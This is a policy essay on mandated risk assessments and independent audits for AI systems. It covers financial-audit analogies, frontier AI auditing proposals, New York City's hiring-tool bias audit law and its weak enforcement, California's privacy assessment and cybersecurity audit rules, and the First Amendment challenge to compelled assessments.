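# Mandated risk assessments and third-party audits for AI systems

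## What a risk assessment does and what an audit does

In a risk assessment, an organisation that develops or uses an AI system describes in writing the harms the system could cause, how likely they are and what the organisation is doing about them. An independent audit is an examination by an outside party, against stated criteria, that ends in a signed opinion or report. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have started to require one or both. New York City requires an audit of some hiring software. California, New York and Illinois make developers of the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) publish assessments, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The EU's rules for very large online platforms require both assessments and audits.

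*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), on the algorithms that choose what people see online, notes that different fields use "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably. This confusion can lead a legislature that wants outside scrutiny to require only self-assessment, which doesn't provide it.

### The comparison with company accounts

The difference is easiest to see in company accounts, because both jobs have long existed there. A company's managers prepare the accounts. They decide what the goods in the warehouse are worth and which customers will probably never pay, and they are responsible for the result. An outside accounting firm then checks the accounts and gives an opinion on them.

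Under *AS 1000* (2024), the general auditing standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a company's financial statements "are management's responsibility". Managers prepare them, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they present the company fairly under the accounting rules. The auditor should assume neither that the managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. An auditor that cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion must either resign or issue a disclaimer of opinion, which is a statement that it cannot give one.

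An AI risk assessment is like a company's financial accounts, and an AI audit is like the auditor's opinion on them. In the assessment, a developer might write that its new model gives no real help to someone planning a cyberattack, describe the tests behind that claim, and list the measures that protect the model from theft. An auditor would then check whether the tests happened as described and whether the security measures exist.

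An auditor can also work without a prior assessment. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for checking things other than past accounts, covers both arrangements. In an "attestation engagement", somebody else, often the company, does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. In a "direct engagement", the auditor does the measuring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), which adapts financial auditing to algorithms, compares the same two approaches. Direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while checking the company's own work is more efficient for large jobs and spares auditors from judging the quality of tests they ran themselves.

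The analogy with financial audits is weak in one respect: accounts mostly record what has already happened, while a risk assessment is largely about what might happen. An auditor can check an inventory figure by counting boxes in a warehouse, but can't check a forecast of next year's cyberattacks that way. The IAASB warns auditors to expect less objective evidence about the future.

### What an assessment is for

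The steps of a risk assessment are fairly standard across industries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for AI. The developer first decides what to assess and how much risk it will accept. It then looks for possible sources of harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the estimates with its limit. Finally, it reduces any risk that is over the limit to an acceptable level.

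The company that builds a system is given the job of assessing it, despite having the most to lose from an unfavorable result, mainly because it knows the most about the system. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment depends on expertise and information that only the system's creators have. An outsider might need months to learn what the engineers already know. According to Selbst, a duty to assess has two main goals. The first is to make firms think about social harms before they build the system, and the second is to leave a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from.

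The record also makes the company answerable. Suppose a developer writes in March that a certain risk is low because a filter blocks dangerous requests, and an accident in June reveals that nobody ever switched the filter on. The document shows that the company also made a false statement, when it did so, and who was responsible. An assessment that stays inside the company may still improve its thinking, but the company becomes accountable to outsiders only if the document reaches somebody who can react. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals in which developers document the expected effects of their systems and submit the documents, or a summary, to a government agency. The agency acts as a "forum", a body to which the developer owes an explanation.

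### What an audit is for, and why it needs criteria

An audit tests whether statements are true and whether promises have been kept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that an organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. Lam and colleagues say an audit has to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. A risk assessment, by contrast, is open-ended and may produce, for example, a ranked list of dangers.

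To reach a pass or a fail, an auditor needs criteria to compare the facts with. These can come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published policy. An auditor can't answer "Is this model safe?" without criteria for safety. In financial audits, accounting rules serve as the criteria. The Center for Audit Quality, a US accounting-industry body (CAQ (2023)), quoted the auditing standard then in force: without those rules, the auditor would have "no uniform standard" for judging a company's accounts.

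In an example from IAASB, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints the company resolved, and another by the number of customers who came back within three months. Both measures are sensible, but they can give opposite answers. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach similar results, and vague expectations do not qualify.

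In an AI audit, the choice of criterion can determine how much work is needed. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is one in ten, 29 clean trials are enough, because a model that failed one time in ten would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047). If the limit is one in a thousand, the tester needs 2,995 clean trials. The framework requires testers to fix the limit before the test, because otherwise they could run 29 trials and then choose a limit that those results meet.

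In accounting, a rulemaker sets the limit, but frontier AI often has no equivalent. Ziosi and colleagues find that experts wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models, and that the science is not settled. An assessment may therefore have to supply the criteria for the audit. The developer writes down which risks it looks for, what level it will tolerate and what it will do above that level, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. Many developers already publish a general policy of this sort, known as a frontier AI framework.

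Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine how an outsider could check whether a company follows such a policy. One option is to turn the policy into a list of specific controls and see whether each is in place. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy is good enough to contain the risk. The distinction matters because a company that promises only to "consider testing where appropriate" will pass almost any compliance review. IAASB allows criteria written for a single engagement, unless they produce a misleading report. It prefers that the report's intended users, or whoever commissioned the work, agree that the criteria suit those users' purposes. A law that requires auditors to check a company against its own policy can let vague promises pass in the same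 way, unless someone else has a say in what the policy contains.

### Internal audit, third-party evaluation and independent audit

Three sorts of checking often go under the name of audit.

Internal audit is a check by company staff who are independent of the team they are checking and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as normal at listed companies and financial firms. Its great advantage is that internal auditors are supposed to have access to everything. Its drawback is that outsiders have little reason to trust it and usually cannot read the results, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes.

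In a third-party evaluation, outsiders test a model. The research organisation METR, for instance, tests models for dangerous capabilities. This work is valuable, but it need not examine the developer's conduct. A tester can establish that a model is bad at writing computer viruses without learning whether the developer kept its promise to train staff, guard the model or report incidents. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers examined whether they kept such promises.

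An audit can use the results of both, but it must conclude whether criteria are met, and the auditor must be independent. Independence is a matter of degree. *R-BED* lists four levels, from least to most independent: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same boss, an internal function with its own reporting line, and an outsider with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An auditor that hopes the client will rehire it next year arguably falls short of the highest level. Lam and colleagues accept that the client may pay the auditor, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The PCAOB standard for US financial auditors also considers appearances. Under it, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality.

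### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also differ in how thoroughly they investigate. The confidence an audit is meant to give is usually called its assurance level, and most professional standards define two levels.

With limited assurance, the auditor does a modest amount of work and reports, roughly, that it saw nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. With reasonable assurance, it does much more work and reports that, in its opinion, the statement is right. Neither is a guarantee. The PCAOB describes reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. Auditors check samples, rely on judgment and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

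Limited assurance is vaguer than reasonable assurance. According to the IAASB, it can range from barely worthwhile to just below reasonable assurance, so the auditor has to summarise the work it did. Without that summary, a reader knows very little about how much assurance the audit provides. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other, so extra work cannot make up for bad criteria. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale for AI companies, the AI Assurance Levels, on which only the higher steps aim to catch deliberate deception.

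Usage varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance" for a continuing review of how an organisation builds its systems and reserves "audit" for a check on results after release.

### How each can fail

The trouble with a risk assessment is that the people who judge the risk work for the developer, which wants to release its product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even if nobody lies, a company can leave an area out of the assessment because it would rather not find a problem there, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

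An audit can fail because it looks at too little. IAASB imagines a company that hires an auditor to report on its successful environmental programmes but not on larger ones that went badly. Similarly, an AI company could get a clean report on its public chatbot when its riskiest model is one that only its own staff use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore recommends that a finding apply only to the uses and conditions in its record, and not to a developer or a family of models in general.

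Limited access is another problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues also warn against audit firms earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose frauds got past their auditors. The term for the result in a Mozilla comment is "audit-washing". The comment is quoted in *AI System Evaluations*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Even a good audit can mislead people who expect too much of it. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

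Some of the groups that answered NTIA's call for comments thought a law should require assessments but not audits. The objections in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) are that audit standards hardly exist and that audits cost too much, with one business group estimating hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost objection seems weak for frontier developers, since that sum is small next to the cost of building the model. The lack of standards is a more serious objection, for the reasons above, but it supports writing better criteria as much as dropping audits, and an assessment that nobody checks still depends on its author's honesty. An audit can't replace an assessment either. IAASB is explicit that an auditor's report cannot replace the company's own process for getting its facts right.

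### Five questions to ask of any rule

Laws use the terms "risk assessment" and "audit" so loosely that the name of a duty is a poor guide to its effect. Five questions give a better idea of what a duty does.

1. **Who writes the document?** It may be the team that built the system, an internal auditor or an outsider. If an outsider, it matters who chose and paid it.
2. **Against what standard?** The law may set a measurable test, point to a technical standard or leave the company to write its own. A risk assessment needs a standard too, since somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.
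3. **With what access?** An auditor who can interview staff and read internal test results can check claims that an auditor with a public login has to take on trust.
4. **Who reads it?** A board, a regulator and the public want different things from a report, and companies will usually hold back some details from the public for security reasons.
5. **What follows from a bad finding?** NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* treats accountability as a chain that runs from disclosure through independent evaluation to consequences such as liability or regulation.

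The last question is easy to forget because a rule can address the other four well and still change nothing. Under the most minimal review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company found to have broken its own safety policy does not have to delay anything.

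## New York City's hiring-tool law, an audit with no risk assessment

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an audit of some hiring software but no risk assessment. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city, the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, began enforcing the law in July 2023. Several groups of researchers have since studied the law. It has mostly worked badly, partly because of how the city wrote it and partly because an audit requirement is hard to apply when nobody has to file anything first.

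### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, about people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that looks for potential candidates who haven't applied.

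The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly in its rules. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. For example, an employer might combine a résumé score from a software tool with a work sample and an interview. The law applies if the résumé score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the software is the same and may lead the employer to reject the same applicants.

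*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was drafting the rules. The city kept the "substantially assist" test, although civil society groups wanted it removed because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt.

### What the employer and the auditor must do

The duties fall on the employer, even though a vendor usually built the tool. The employer must post the audit summary on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used, which qualifications it will assess and how to request an alternative process. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough, and the employer doesn't have to provide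 an alternative.

An auditor fails the independence test if it helped to build, distribute or use the tool, if it works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if it has a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The test has no specific provision on selling other services to the client. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and found that some firms sold help with preparing for an audit or advice on fixing the problems it revealed. Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had their own staff do early audits, on the theory that another department was independent enough, which is hard to reconcile with the rule.

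The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law penalizes employers for skipping the audit, the publication or the notice, but not for a bad audit result, and DCWP's guidance confirms that a bad result doesn't oblige them to take any specific action. Other laws against discrimination still apply. A separate city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination laws.

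### The impact ratio

The auditor's main job is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. DCWP's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, and these are four of its fourteen combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
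|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest rate, so their ratio is 1. The tool selected Black men at about 81% of that rate. The auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, and the combined table can reveal a lot. In this example, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.979, which looks close to parity.

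US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other pass mark, so the auditor reports a table of numbers without passing or failing the tool.

In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. Native American women are the only group below 0.8 in the city's example, but if the tool had selected eight of the 17 instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may therefore leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as it explains the omission and still reports the group's numbers. This exception makes statistical sense, but it also lets an auditor omit the one ratio in the example that would attract attention. Wright and colleagues found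 that published audits had left out 20% of ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

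### What the ratio can't show

The formula doesn't take into account how well anyone does the job. A tool that picked people at random would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group and be useless for hiring. The rules allow made-up test data when there isn't enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues, who studied 116 published audits, found some based on fake applicants with randomly generated scores. A low ratio also doesn't show whether the tool is measuring something the job requires.

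The required categories are race, ethnicity and sex, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that marks down older applicants or people with disabilities.

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the calculations left out some applicants who hadn't stated their race or sex. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered all the others. Leaving them out can make the reported ratio wrong. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants don't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely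 to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Finally, the audit results an employer posts may reflect little of its own hiring. Several employers can pool their data for one audit, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results.

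### The case for a fixed metric

The impact ratio has the advantage of being simple to calculate. The auditor needs only two counts for each group, and US employers already know the calculation from federal guidelines. Anyone with a calculator can check the result, whereas frontier AI auditors have no settled criteria to work with. In principle, a job seeker could also compare employers to see which has the widest gaps. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that a mandatory, standardised metric was important, although one added that it has to suit its purpose.

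The audits have been harder to compare in practice. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor follows the definition, because the denominator is always the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom over everything except the formula. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules largely leave it to the auditor how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split. Honest auditors struggled too, because the vendor often held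 the data and had no duty under this law to hand it over.

Most of these problems look fixable. The city could specify the data and the comparison group as exactly as it specifies the formula, and the audits would still be fairly cheap. The defence is therefore a good argument for keeping a fixed metric, as long as nobody treats that metric as a full evaluation of the tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

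Even a perfect metric would not help if employers never commissioned the audit. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the published audits and notices of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

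They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but it doesn't show how many of them were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. For example, an employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere obscure. It might also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Some of these are violations and some aren't, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and the researchers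 had no way to check.

Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These findings are consistent with selective publication, though Wright and colleagues say they can't prove it.

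Later research found more audits and less favorable results. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the nine out of 386. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though an employer that had stopped using its tool wouldn't have needed one.

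### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

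Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They add that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the department missed most of the problems among companies that had at least tried to comply, and the review gave it no information about the rest.

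For those, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and the complaint system hardly worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even with a working hotline, job seekers would have needed to know that a tool had screened them and that the law covered it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has that power and rarely uses it.

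DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a department that waits for complaints and loses most of them wouldn't see widespread violations even if they existed. DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

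The department has become more aggressive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

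### What a filed assessment would add

More staff should help DCWP catch bad audits, but missing ones are harder to catch. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool, which depends on how much weight it gives the tool's output, and nobody outside the company sees the reasoning. An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to file the decision or even write it down, so an inspector has to investigate each company without a record to start from.

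A short risk assessment would give the inspector written claims to check. The employer would name the tool, describe what it does, state how much its score counts and explain why the audit duty does or doesn't apply. Any false statement would then be on record. The assessment could also cover age, disability and whether the tool predicts job performance, none of which the ratio measures.

This would work only if the duty to assess covered more tools than the duty to audit. If both used the "substantially assist" test, an employer that considered itself exempt from one would consider itself exempt from both, and the city would be no better informed. The simplest trigger would be any use of software to score or rank applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the agency before they use a covered tool, and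 that the agency publish all the audits in one place. That would make existing audits easy to find, but the city would still need the assessments to identify employers that should have an audit. California's privacy rules already require assessments for some automated decisions.

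## California's privacy rules, with assessments for automated decisions and audits for security

Under California's privacy rules, a business that lets software decide who gets a job or a loan must write a risk assessment, but no outsider has to check it. The same rules require yearly cybersecurity audits for businesses that handle a lot of personal data.

The rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 to enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy law. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, as the agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), and they took effect on January 1, 2026.

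### When a business must assess

The final text of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) lists six activities that require a risk assessment. Some, such as selling personal information, needn't involve AI. The most relevant to AI is using "automated decisionmaking technology" for a significant decision, meaning one that gives or denies someone a loan, housing, education, work, pay or healthcare. The regulations give the example of an employer that films job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire.

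This trigger covers only software that makes the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on every recommendation doesn't meet that test. A recruiter who reads the software's ranking alongside the résumés probably does, in which case this trigger wouldn't apply to the employer. New York City's hiring law would still cover the same tool if the ranking counted for more than any other factor. California's first draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency narrowed it after public comments, as it explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

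Another trigger covers some of the tools that this one misses. A business must assess any automated processing that infers traits such as ability, reliability or health from systematic observation of its job applicants, students or workers, regardless of who makes the final decision. An employer that films interviews and uses software to score the candidates would probably need an assessment even if a manager did the hiring.

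A business must also conduct an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train a system for significant decisions, or to train facial-recognition, emotion-recognition or similar technology. "Intends" includes letting others use the information that way. The agency removed an explicit reference to generative models from the draft, so training a general chatbot doesn't automatically require an assessment. A developer that allows its customers to make hiring decisions with the chatbot might still need one.

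A business that supplies an automated decision system trained on personal information must give its customers all the facts it has available that they need for their own assessments. New York's law imposes no such duty, and auditors there struggled to get data from vendors.

### What the assessment weighs and who sees it

The business must determine whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to consumers, the business, other stakeholders and the public. Privacy has a broad meaning in the regulations, whose examples of harm include illegal discrimination, lost economic opportunities, physical danger and emotional distress. The business must also state a specific purpose ("to improve our services" is too vague), list the data it will use, explain the system's logic and limitations, describe its safeguards and record whether it will go ahead.

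The regulations' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do, and the regulations give no formula for weighing them. The agency has some leverage through a separate rule that limits the use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

Someone with the authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. The report must name the people who did so, except lawyers who gave legal advice. Staff who work on the processing must contribute, and the business may also consult outside experts or affected people.

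In a short yearly filing, the business reports how many assessments it carried out for each activity and which categories of personal information they involved. An executive attests, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments and that the filed information is true. The draft rules would also have required the business to file an abridged version of the assessments and an executive to certify having reviewed, understood and approved all of them. The agency dropped both requirements to reduce the work for businesses.

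The agency or the state attorney general can demand the full "risk assessment report" at any time, and the business has 30 days to submit it. But the definition of that report leaves out the benefits and harms, which the business has to identify but doesn't have to write down. In the emotion-recognition example, the agency would learn how the software works, what safeguards the employer planned and that the employer decided to use it. It might not learn that the employer expected the software to misjudge candidates with facial paralysis, or why the employer went ahead anyway.

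In its statement of reasons, the agency explains this omission as a way to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The agency also removed a requirement to explain how the safeguards address the harms. It could still ask about the weighing in an investigation, but a business that wrote nothing down would have little to hand over. This seems like a serious mistake because a record of the company's reasoning is one of the main benefits of an assessment. The agency must also publish a summary of the assessments filed with it. From these filings, it can report how many assessments businesses did for automated decisions, but not what the assessments concluded.

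### How the security audit works

The security audit requirement applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also applies to businesses above the CCPA's revenue threshold if, in the previous year, they processed personal information on at least 250,000 people or households, or sensitive information on at least 50,000 people.

The auditor can be an outside firm or an employee, but must understand cybersecurity, follow accepted auditing standards and be free from the company's influence. Auditors can't check security procedures they wrote or a security program they helped run.

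Internal auditors must meet extra conditions. The highest-ranking auditor must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity, and that executive must set the auditor's pay and conduct any performance review. This stops the head of security from punishing an auditor for a bad report. The regulations call this auditor independent, but the auditor still depends on the company for a salary, and other executives may not welcome a finding that is expensive to fix. The draft regulations required internal auditors to report to the board, as they normally do, but the agency removed that requirement.

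California's rules on evidence are much stronger than New York's. The business must provide all the relevant information the auditor requests and must not misrepresent relevant facts. The auditor can't rely primarily on management's word and has to cite specific evidence, such as documents, tests and interviews. The audit report describes the weaknesses that increase the risk to personal information and the business's plan and timetable for fixing them.

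The audit report goes to an executive responsible for cybersecurity. The agency gets only a certificate, in which an executive declares under penalty of perjury that the business completed the audit and didn't try to influence the auditor's decisions. Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026) notes that the regulations don't expressly require the business to submit the report. A company could therefore truthfully file the certificate even if the audit found that its security was terrible.

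Most of the deadlines are still ahead:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess a new activity | Before it starts |
| Assess an activity that began before 2026 and continues | December 31, 2027 |
| File information on assessments done in 2026 and 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| First audit report, if 2026 revenue was over $100 million | April 1, 2028 |
| First audit report, if 2027 revenue was $50 million to $100 million | April 1, 2029 |
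| First audit report, if 2028 revenue was under $50 million | April 1, 2030 |

The first audits will cover the year starting January 1, 2027. Businesses must review their risk assessments at least every three years and update them within 45 days of a change that increases the risks or weakens the safeguards.

### Why California audits security but not decisions

The split between cybersecurity audits and risk assessments comes from the statute, not from the California Privacy Protection Agency. The statute, which the agency quoted in an early draft of its rules, requires the agency to mandate yearly cybersecurity audits and to ensure that they are "thorough and independent". It lists risk assessments separately.

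California probably designed the law this way because security has established controls to audit against. The regulations list 18 components of a security program for the auditor to check where they apply, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, software updates and plans for handling incidents. An auditor can check whether employees need a second form of identification to log in, but has no comparable test for whether faster loan decisions justify a few more wrong refusals. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions on that question, which the international assurance standard treats as a sign that the criteria are unsuitable.

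The difficulty of weighing harms against benefits only partly explains why California requires audits for security but not for risk assessments. Security audits also involve judgment, because the auditor decides which components apply and whether the security program suits the company's size, given the available technology and its cost. And much of a risk assessment is factual. An auditor could check whether the software uses only the data listed, whether the safeguards exist and whether the business finished the assessment before launch. Auditors can even measure some signs of discrimination, as they do with New York's impact ratio. There is good reason not to audit the company's conclusion about harms and benefits, but that doesn't justify leaving the facts unchecked.

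### The free-speech objection to compelled assessments

Assessment duties also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. California faced this problem with an earlier law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which covers online services that children are likely to use. The act required businesses to write a "data protection impact assessment" of how a service might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful or "potentially harmful" content. Businesses also had to plan how to reduce those risks and give the assessment to the attorney general on request.

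NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued, and a federal district court blocked the whole act in September 2023 while the case continued. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the assessment duty. Judge Smith wrote for the court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) that the duty compelled speech because businesses had to give an opinion on whether material might harm children. Tech Policy Press' *Federal Appeals Court Narrows Injunction of California Age-Appropriate Design Code* notes that this is a subjective question about content. Businesses also had to reduce children's exposure to material they judged potentially harmful, which in the court's view turned them into "censors for the State".

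California replied that the act regulated business conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The court rejected this because the duty required businesses to judge content. It also rejected the idea that keeping the assessments confidential would solve the problem, since businesses still had to write them. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. The duty failed because the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters.

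The court objected to this compelled assessment because it concerned the risk of children seeing speech that the state disapproved of. It accepted that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be constitutional.

The appeals court lifted the block on the rest of the act and told the district court to consider whether those parts could stand without the assessment duty, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Paves the Way for California Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024). In 2025 the district court decided they couldn't and blocked the whole act again. California appealed, and NetChoice (2025) defended the decision in a brief that August. Friel (2026), in *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments*, still treats the assessment duty as struck down and asks whether the same reasoning threatens the risk assessments in consumer privacy laws.

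Whether an AI law's assessment duty survives a free speech challenge probably depends most on what must be assessed. Estimating how often loan software makes mistakes, or how easily someone could steal a model, concerns how a product works, while a duty to judge whether a chatbot's political answers are "harmful" is much closer to the duty the court blocked. Frontier models are a harder case because they mostly produce text, and a challenger could describe even instructions for a weapon as speech. Still, a law about catastrophic risks, like California's frontier AI law, should be easier to defend than one about offensive content.

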